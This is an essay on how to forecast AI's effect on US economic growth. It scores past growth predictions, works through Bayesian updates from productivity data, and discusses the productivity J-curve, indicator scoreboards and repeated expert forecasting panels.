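Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve judge that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far. US productivity growth picked up in recent years, but mostly before companies began using generative AI, so the researchers attribute the pickup to other causes. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

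A rough calculation suggests that the effect is hard to find because it is small. Korinek and colleagues estimated that AI was used for 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. If AI makes that work 35 percent more productive, as in their modest scenario, their formula gives a TFP gain of 0.014 × 0.30 × 0.60, or about 0.25 percent. Spread over the three and a half years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, that is 0.07 percentage points a year.

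Todd cites a higher figure for use, that AI assisted 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. With that figure, the same formula gives a total gain of about 1 percent, or roughly a third of a point a year. Even that gain would be easy to miss, because the latest revision to annual productivity growth was 0.3 points. Furman thinks he sees small signs of a gain from AI use but calls them debatable.

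### Scoring the growth claims

Few people have made growth claims precise enough to score, and most of those claims are not yet due.

| Claim | When it falls due | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goldman Sachs (2023): AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth in the ten years after most businesses adopt it | Ten years after wide adoption | Not due; most companies use AI lightly or not at all |
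| Timothy B. Lee: 90% chance that US growth stays below 3.5% in 2026 | Early 2027 | Very likely correct |
| Elon Musk (late 2025): double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months | Mid-2027 at the latest | Not due; best quarter so far 4.3% |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues: US growth averages 2.5% in 2025–2029 | 2030 | On course; 2.1% in 2025 |
| Matthew Barnett (2025): no US growth above 15% in any year from 2025 to 2029 | 2030 | Correct so far |

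Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, gave his odds in a set of predictions for 2026, according to the newsletter *The Trajectory*. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, reports an early estimate of 2.9 percent GDP growth for the fourth quarter of 2026. If that is right, the economy will grow by about 2.9 percent from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. Fourth-quarter growth would have to reach 5.4 percent for growth over that period to reach 3.5 percent. Growth from average GDP in 2025 to average GDP in 2026 will be even lower.

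If Lee is right, his Brier score will be an excellent 0.01, but the claim was an easy prediction. US growth exceeded 3.5 percent in only two or three of the 25 years from 2001 to 2025, so a forecaster could have given about the same odds without considering AI.

Musk didn't say whether he meant a full year of double-digit growth or a single quarter at that annual rate. Even a single quarter of 10 percent growth would be the first since 1978, apart from the rebound from the pandemic in 2020. To reach that rate, the economy would have to grow by 2.4 percent in three months, compared with about 1.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. His claim will probably turn out to be wrong, but its deadline is about the middle of 2027.

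The Goldman Sachs projection may never get a clear score, because economists can disagree about when its ten-year period began. If productivity growth is below the projection in 2032, a defender could say that the period had only just begun.

### Has AI already passed the descriptions for 2030?

Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of economic growth under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Four years before that date, AI has exceeded part of what the slow scenario describes and has begun to match the rapid scenario in mathematics.

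In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. The research group METR measures the length of programming tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Todd reports that the length at 80 percent success passed three hours in April 2026 and looks likely to reach about six by the end of the year. The length at 50 percent success is greater, so AI has probably passed the scenario's mark. But freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, and the scenario also requires AI to match people on cost.

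The moderate scenario requires AI to complete almost all programming jobs that take a person five days, or about 40 hours. *The Trajectory* reports that in METR's data, the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. At that pace, AI would complete 40-hour tasks with 80 percent success in mid-2028, though completing almost all of them would require a higher success rate. The physical parts of the scenario are further off. Robotaxis still can't drive everywhere a person can, and household robots don't yet wash dishes at human speed.

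In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI has begun to speed up research this much in mathematics, where Todd notes that it had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. It has not done so across science, and no such robots exist.

These results make the slow-progress scenario for 2030 less likely. The economists gave it a 38.6 percent chance on average. If a forecaster with their average views now ruled it out and divided its probability between the other two scenarios in proportion to their existing probabilities, the probability she gives rapid progress would rise from 14 to 23 percent. The economists saw a 5 percent chance of growth above 10 percent in the late 2040s if progress is rapid. The rapid scenario would therefore add 1.1 percentage points to her overall chance of such growth, up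 from 0.7.

The slow scenario probably can't be ruled out. A panel in 2030 will choose the scenario that fits best overall, and it could still choose the slow one if robots and everyday reliability lag far behind. More likely, AI will match the rapid scenario in some work and the slow scenario in other work. The survey has no growth forecast for that mixed outcome. The economists' 3.5 percent forecast was for a world where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical jobs. Growth could be slower if AI were superhuman at mathematics but robots were still clumsy, because the work that AI can't do would hold back the rest.

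### Does being wrong about AI mean being wrong about growth?

Lee's predictions for 2026 show that a forecaster can greatly underestimate AI progress and still be right about economic growth. He expected Anthropic's revenue to reach $15 billion, but by September the company was earning that much in less than three months. His growth forecast, made at the same time, is about to come true.

Part of the reason is that the sums are still small relative to the economy. Respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated AI revenue by about $14 billion a year, which is nearly half of the true figure but only about 0.04 percent of US GDP. Such errors will matter more if revenue keeps growing. A rise from $100 billion to $300 billion in one year would equal about 0.6 percent of GDP, and the increase from another tripling would equal 1.8 percent. The effect on growth would be smaller, because customers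 would cut some other spending to pay for AI, and AI companies would spend part of the money on imported chips.

Better benchmark scores also don't guarantee more output. *The Trajectory* reports a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks on their own software projects when they used AI. The trial used tools from early 2025, and today's are much better. But the models the programmers used already scored well on coding tests, so a forecaster could have predicted those scores perfectly and still been badly wrong about how the models would affect the programmers' work.

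Past underestimates of AI progress are a good reason to expect capable AI sooner. They are much weaker evidence about how quickly companies will reorganise around it, or how much growth would follow. The tournament results support that caution, since participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run threats to humanity. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

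The growth record so far isn't much evidence against a boom either, because some people who expected fast AI progress also expected ordinary growth for now. Todd, for example, thought human-level AI might arrive by 2030 but wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while.

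## How far should early data move a long-range probability?

A forecaster who puts a probability on very fast growth by 2040 will see more than fifty quarterly productivity reports before she knows the outcome. How much each report should change her probability depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how likely the reported data would be if very fast growth will happen by 2040, divided by how likely the data would be if it won't.

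### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that the United States is on a high-growth path, meaning GDP growth above 5 percent a year by the late 2030s. She thinks output per hour has a 40 percent chance of growing by at least 3 percent a year over the next two years if the country is on this path, and a 10 percent chance if it is not.

If productivity does grow that fast, the likelihood ratio is 40/10, or 4. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31 percent. If it doesn't, the ratio is 60/90, or two thirds. Her odds fall to 2:27, and her probability falls only to 7 percent.

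Seeing 3 percent growth would raise her probability by 21 points, while not seeing it would lower it by only 3. The drop is small because she doesn't expect 3 percent growth on either path, so its absence is weak evidence. Her overall chance of seeing it is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 13 percent. A 13 percent chance of gaining 21 points balances an 87 percent chance of losing 3, so her expected probability after two years is still 10 percent. If she expected the later probability to be higher, she should raise her current one now.

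The longer faster growth fails to appear, the more its absence should lower the probability of the high-growth path. Suppose a forecaster initially gives that path a 10 percent probability. She thinks a two-year stretch of 3 percent growth has a 90 percent chance of occurring by 2034 on that path and a 30 percent chance otherwise. If none has occurred by then, the likelihood ratio is 10/70, and her probability should fall from 10 percent to 1.6 percent. To make that update honestly, she has to write down the 90 percent estimate before she sees the data.

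### Why productivity figures are weak evidence

Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, found that quarterly productivity growth between 1947 and 2006 had a standard deviation of nearly 4 points at an annualised rate, and was above 5 percent or below zero in 43 percent of quarters. If quarters are independent, a two-year average has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. With an underlying trend of 2 percent, the average would reach 3 percent or more by chance about 24 percent of the time. The true figure may be lower, because the early post-war decades were unusually volatile. But if the forecaster used 24 percent instead of 10 for this chance, the same good news would raise her probability to 16 percent, not 31.

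Business cycles add longer swings. Productivity typically falls in a recession and rises sharply as the recovery begins, so 3 percent growth right after a recession is poor evidence of anything new. Gaps of at least two percentage points between output and job growth are also common, occurring in nearly a third of years since 1950, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

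Statisticians also revise the figures. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, compared early estimates of quarterly GDP growth from 1999 to 2022 with the latest ones. The first estimate of real growth differed from the latest by 1.2 percentage points on average, and the third estimate, published two months after the first, was hardly closer. For quarterly productivity growth, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the third estimate differs from the first by between −1.1 and +1.4 percentage points about 80 percent of the time. Many of these errors cancel over several years, but a small revision to a multi-year average can matter more than a large revision to one quarter.

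GDP also misses some benefits, such as free services and improvements in quality, but it can still show a boom. If statisticians miss half a point of growth every year, measured growth is always too low, but a two-point rise in growth still shows up in full. The missing benefits hide an acceleration only if the amount of growth missed rises as growth speeds up.

### How long does it take to detect a change in trend?

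Economists try to separate trend from noise with models in which the economy switches between a low-growth and a high-growth regime. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) uses a model in which trend productivity growth is either 1.3 or 3.0 percent. The model also uses wages and consumption per hour of work, which should follow the same trend as productivity. With the data available at the time, it would have detected the shifts of 1997 and 2005 within about two years, sooner than most economists recognised the 1990s acceleration.

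The model has also given false alarms, mostly around recessions, and it can miss a change. In November 2006 its developers, Kahn and Rich, concluded that the trend remained strong. They had seen warning signs for about a year, but these disappeared when the government revised wage growth upwards. Economists now date the slowdown to 2005.

A data revision had a similar effect in 2024. With data up to August, the model still indicated low growth. Statisticians then raised their estimate of productivity growth since 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year, and their estimates of wage and consumption growth by somewhat more. By November, the model's probability of a high-growth regime was 41 percent, largely because of these changes to past figures.

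The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a related model with data to the end of 2025. It estimates a 57 percent probability of a high-growth era from labour productivity, but only 21 percent from TFP. Heavy investment in AI equipment could explain the difference, since it raises output per hour without raising TFP. The two measures also diverged in the mid-1990s, before the computer boom became clear, but one earlier boom is weak evidence that another will follow.

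Even if forecasters were certain that the economy was in the high-growth regime, explosive GDP growth of 15 percent would be only slightly more likely, though a few years of 3.5 or 4 percent would be much more likely. The regime's trend is about 3 percent, which the United States sustained from the late 1940s to the early 1970s and again around 2000, and growth did not become explosive either time.

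### The productivity J-curve

Official figures can also understate productivity growth when companies start using a new technology. A company that adopts AI has to redesign its work, retrain staff and develop new products. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that statisticians count the labour and equipment used for this, but mostly not the assets it creates. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first. Later, the uncounted assets help produce goods that statisticians do count, so measured productivity grows faster than true productivity. On a graph, the error dips and then rises in a J shape.

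In their model, the amount of TFP growth that official figures miss is

m × s × (g_I − g_K)

where m is the unmeasured investment that accompanies each dollar of measured investment, and s is measured investment as a share of output. The growth rates of investment and of the capital stock are g_I and g_K. Suppose AI investment is 2.5 percent of GDP, about what data centres cost now, and each dollar comes with another dollar of hidden investment. If AI investment grows by 40 percent a year and the stock of AI capital by 20 percent, official figures miss 1 × 0.025 × 0.20, or half a point of growth. If investment then stops growing while the stock still grows by 20 percent, they overstate growth by half a point. Once both grow at the same rate, the error disappears.

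Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that AI could account for the whole shortfall in US growth in 2017, about 0.55 points, if each dollar of AI investment came with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment. They considered this plausible for that year but not for earlier years, when companies spent much less on AI. In a later version, which mainly measured the effects of software and computer hardware, they estimated that true TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017, which means the official figures missed about 0.3 points of growth a year.

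So the J-curve can hide a modest acceleration in growth but hardly a large one. To hide 5 points of growth in the example above, companies would have to make $10 of hidden investment for every dollar they invest in AI. That would mean spending a quarter of GDP on reorganising themselves around AI.

### Can the J-curve be refuted?

The theory that AI investment pays off after a lag becomes an excuse for weak productivity if nobody says when the payoff should come. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) calls the theory the "definitive answer" to the question of where the returns on AI are, and notes that the lag can last 20 to 30 years. If weak productivity is taken to mean that companies are investing, and strong productivity that the investment has paid off, no result counts against a coming boom.

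A forecaster who uses the J-curve to discount slow early growth must also give less weight to fast early growth. Suppose she lowers the chance of early 3 percent growth on the high-growth path from 40 to 20 percent because of the J-curve. Slow growth then reduces her probability of the high-growth path only from 10 to 9 percent, but fast growth raises it only to 18 percent instead of 31.

The theory makes predictions that could fail. If AI investment levels off for several years and measured productivity doesn't speed up, the hidden assets were probably worth little. Company data could test the theory sooner. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau research in which most firms that adopted industrial AI had disruptions at first and improvements later. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* assumes that the gains emerge over 24 to 42 months, so companies that adopted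 AI in early 2024 should have clear gains by late 2027.

Share prices are another check, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer hidden assets from the amount by which a company's market value exceeds its measured assets. A lasting collapse in that premium among heavy users of AI would be evidence against their view. Brynjolfsson has also accepted a deadline of 2029, when his bet with Robert Gordon ends.

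### Which early signs separate the camps?

AI Frontiers proposes data for testing the three assumptions behind the range of growth forecasts: whether AI can learn hard tasks, whether institutions will let companies use it, and whether it can automate research. The first three rows of the table correspond to these assumptions, and the other rows follow from the growth models.

| Sign | If AI adds little to growth | If a high-growth path has begun |
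| --- | --- | --- |
| Wages | Fall for copywriters but hold up for nurses, teachers and tradespeople | Gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining can explain |
| Use in regulated work | Levels off in health care and similar sectors | Keeps accelerating there |
| Research | Output depends on the number of researchers | Output rises with spending on computing; more patents per research dollar and more successful drug trials |
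| Task-level automation | AI assists with a few percent of all work by 2030 | AI takes over whole tasks and is used for 12 to 30 percent of all work by 2030 |
| Investment as a share of GDP | Levels off or falls as returns disappoint | Keeps rising, paid for increasingly by AI revenue |
| Prices in automated sectors | Fall slowly, or fall fast while the sectors' share of spending shrinks | Fall fast, and people buy so much more that the share of spending holds up |

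In May 2026 AI Frontiers judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics. Wage gaps weren't narrowing, and Census Bureau data showed that fewer than 10 percent of businesses in most sectors were using AI. Since people who expect explosive growth mostly expect it later, these data should lower their probabilities only a little.

A narrowing wage gap does not reliably show that AI has learned hard tasks. Accountants earn more than home health aides, so the gap would also narrow if AI lowered accountants' pay but not aides', even if it had learned no hard tasks. Job losses are ambiguous too. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a dashboard that tracks 4.6 million workers in near-real time and shows falling employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. Such losses are also consistent with Acemoglu's cautious view, under which workers could lose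 these jobs and move to others with little effect on total output.

Rising investment is consistent with both a boom and a bubble. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that the five largest spenders could account for about 19 percent of US private fixed investment in 2027. This spending shows what companies expect, but it will help distinguish a boom from a bubble only when they have to pay for further investment out of what AI earns. Task-level automation and prices bear more directly on the disagreement over fast growth, because such growth needs both a great deal of automated work and buyers for what it produces.

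### A scoreboard of twelve indicators

Some economists have tried to grade such signs by formula. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) tested whether growth was about to accelerate without limit and concluded that it was not. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* builds on his tests with twelve indicators. For each, the lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate the range of values that ordinary variation would produce. A value in the top fifth of that range counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one in the top twentieth counts as strong evidence.

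In July 2026 the lab saw no decisive evidence. Six indicators were neutral, including growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity. Four gave mild evidence, including real interest rates and electricity generation. The two that gave strong evidence were capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research.

Those two indicators deserve less weight than their label suggests. The lab compares current values with the trend's level in 2010, so an indicator that has kept rising since then can score as strong. Both were rising long before generative AI, and a forecaster who expects ordinary growth would expect them to keep rising. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, notes that labour's share of income fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022, but finds no further fall due to AI up to early 2026.

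### Scoring forecasters before the date

Organisers can ask short-range questions whose answers should change the long-range probability. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, some questions from the 2022 forecasting tournament that fall due in 2030 are of this kind, including one on the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services. The best questions of this kind draw very different answers from the camps.

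But a good score on a linked question doesn't show that the forecaster has the link right. In the worked example, she sets the long-range probability at 31 percent if productivity grows quickly and 7 percent if it doesn't. In two years, organisers can score her 13 percent forecast that productivity will grow quickly, but neither of those conditional probabilities.

Another method is to ask people to predict what a panel of experts will later conclude. Organisers can then score forecasts on vague questions, such as whether AI progress was rapid. This method can also discourage stubbornness, because someone who will never change his own mind still has to predict what his peers will say.

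The blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the answers are easy to misread. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. She thinks the panel has a 90 percent chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" should then be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36 percent. The organisers had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid", but reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. They corrected the wording after the criticism.

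The later survey by Karger and colleagues also asked respondents to predict a panel's judgement, so its probabilities need to be interpreted with similar care. An economist might expect the panel to recognise rapid progress 90 percent of the time when it has happened, and to report it wrongly 5 percent of the time when it hasn't. If she then answers 14 percent, she is giving rapid progress itself about an 11 percent chance.

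Rewarding people for predicting later opinion can also reward shared mistakes. Someone who predicted in 2001 that many economists would still believe in a permanent productivity surge in 2007 would have earned an excellent score, even though that belief was wrong.

### What a repeated panel adds

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks many of the same people about AI every month. According to the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger, it is a three-year project that began in 2025, and its first surveys included almost 350 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

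Some of the long-range questions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) have already produced results. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution settled that question in 2026. Like the Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament, this one could resolve early only if AI succeeded.

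Asking forecasters the same question again also shows how much they update. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 that 264 experts and superforecasters made in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. On a scale that runs up to 10, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants changed their forecast by no more than one point.

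That may have been too little. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour programming tasks with 80 percent success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. But large revisions aren't necessarily better. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) finds that forecasters moved their dates for general AI earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Each change could reflect new information or overreaction to the year's news.

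Organisers could separate the two by asking panellists for likelihoods in advance. If an economist says that 3 percent productivity growth would raise her probability of a boom from 10 to 31 percent, they can check two years later whether she moved that far. This would test whether she follows her own reasoning, not whether 31 percent was right. LEAP may be too short for this, because its three years end in 2028 and its question about rapid progress depends on a panel vote in 2030.
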